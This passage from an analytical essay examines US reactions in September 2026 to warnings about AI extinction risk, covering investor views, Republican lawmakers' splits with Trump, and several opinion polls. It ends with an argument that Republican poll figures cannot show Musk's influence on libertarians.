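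The investors were pleased with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 308 words that leaves companies to monitor themselves. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told a reporter that it was "no substitute for hard law". But Musk had also signed the Accord, and his own proposal in July had relied on companies reviewing one another. He asked for so little that an investor could welcome self-policing and agree with him completely without ever having worried about extinction, so it is almost impossible to tell whether he persuaded anyone in the industry.

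People who go to investment events during Tech Week are also not a representative sample of founders. The report does suggest that the September warnings hadn't deterred investment in AI, at least in its military uses. It also says some critics thought Altman and Amodei had called for a slowdown to please investors before their companies went public. That theory is plausible only if investors favor caution, and those in San Francisco were celebrating the lack of it.

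### Republicans in Congress

When MS NOW asked Republican lawmakers about Trump's posts, more than a dozen said they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's position "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species. Representative Ralph Norman, who usually sides with Trump, said he didn't think the concerns were a hoax.

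Senator Thom Tillis gave the most interesting reason. He said that anyone telling the president it was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis was treating the companies as witnesses, as campaigners had hoped, but their evidence impressed him and he didn't mention anyone's libertarian record. The only company he named was Anthropic, whose chief executive has no such record.

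Josh Hawley's dissent is less informative, because he would have disagreed with Trump on this subject even if Coxon had kept his job. He had already introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, and he has criticised technology companies for years.

Other Republicans stood by the president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, pointed out that the election was 49 days away and said the media were getting "spun up" over an invented catastrophe. He also narrowed Trump's claim, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published five days after the outlet's first report, described Republicans in Congress who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. These lawmakers seemed to trust the technology but not the largest companies that make it.

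Congress had about 270 Republicans, so a dozen or so is roughly one in twenty, and journalists spoke to only some of the rest. Raw Story is also a left-leaning site, inclined to report Republican disputes. Both groups of Republicans clearly existed, but nobody has counted them. Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) found lawmakers divided over whether slowing down would let China win. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus on what to do, while Trump opposed regulation. The House then recessed until after the election.

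### The polls

Voters were more worried about AI than the president was. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, beginning ten days after Trump's posts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Republicans were less worried about the pace than Democrats, but a small majority of them also thought AI was developing too quickly.

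*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, directly after the posts, with a margin of error of 4 points. The table gives the results of both polls by party.

| Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 76% | 80% | 73% |
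| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| Trump puts innovation before safety | *Trump and AI* | 55% | 63% | 42% |

In the September online poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of what he was doing about AI. Another 42% had no opinion, and 18% disapproved. Many had perhaps not yet noticed his posts calling the danger a hoax. Still, only 18% of Republicans put innovation ahead of safety, fewer than a president would normally expect from his own party after making such a claim.

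The parties look close together on safety and far apart on speed, and the pollsters' questions probably explain much of that. Hardly anyone opposes safety, but someone can want safe AI and still want America to build it quickly, especially if he is thinking about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to Politico's poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of other countries. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the same poll's findings, since people can accept that a disaster is possible without being terrified of it.

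Other pollsters got similar results:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Some 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
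- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) on 7 October, found that most voters wanted new regulations.

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than Politico's 63%, but being concerned about a threat is different from thinking it could happen. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, pointed out that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. That is close to Dean Ball's view of the risk and rather far from Coxon's.

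Voters had not decided which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage a week later. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A respected messenger might therefore still have been able to influence voters.

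These polls don't show that anyone changed their view. Measuring a change requires asking the same question in the same way before and after the event, and none of the published summaries gives an earlier result for the same wording. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% later in the month. The 14-point difference may have nothing to do with events, because Gold's figure comes from a different poll, of voters instead of all adults.

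In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's July survey, which used yet another wording, large and almost equal majorities of both parties called AI risky for society. That suggests many people were uneasy before Coxon or Musk said anything in September. Comparing this result with the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll does not show that Trump divided the parties, because a Republican could have called AI risky in July and still said in September that its speed was about right.

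Johnston cites the only measurement of change, a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. The week's events clearly got people's attention, but an issue can also become more important to people who think the warnings are a fraud, as it did to Trump.

Some people who were calm about AI had no answer to the warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, who worried that AI would make people lazy and lonely but wasn't bothered by its speed because she expected it to keep progressing anyway. She didn't accuse anyone of greed or identify a flaw in Amodei's reasoning. Many voters presumably think as she does, with little influence from Musk or his critics.

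### Why Republicans are a poor substitute for libertarians

None of these polls appears to report libertarians' answers separately. Fox News (2026) published unusually detailed tables from its poll of 11 to 14 September, with results for white evangelicals, union households, men without a college degree, Republicans who do and do not support Trump's MAGA movement, and voters grouped from very liberal to very conservative. But the tables had no category for people who want less government in both economic and personal life.

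Republicans are a poor stand-in for libertarians because the two groups want different things. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Republicans thought protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, and that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China. A libertarian might well object to both as reasons for the state to manage an industry. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, attacked the same remark by Altman that Ibrahim defended in Reason, objecting to "a handful of tech oligarchs" deciding which risks everyone else must accept.

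Republicans differ greatly in how they feel about Trump. In the Fox News poll, 98% of MAGA Republicans approved of his performance, against 53% of other Republicans. A change in Republican opinion after 14 September might therefore reflect loyalty to Trump or irritation with him, rather than opinions of Musk. Many libertarians belong to neither party and would not be counted among the Republicans.

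Even a large effect on libertarians might not show up in the figure for all Republicans. Suppose that 15% of Republicans are libertarians, and that Musk raised the share of them who think AI is developing too fast by 20 points. If he affected nobody else, the figure for all Republicans would rise by only 3 points, which a poll of this size could easily miss. If Trump's posts meanwhile lowered the share among the other 85% by 5 points, the overall figure would fall by more than a point. Anyone who used that figure to judge Musk's influence on libertarians would wrongly conclude that he had made them less likely to think AI is developing too fast.
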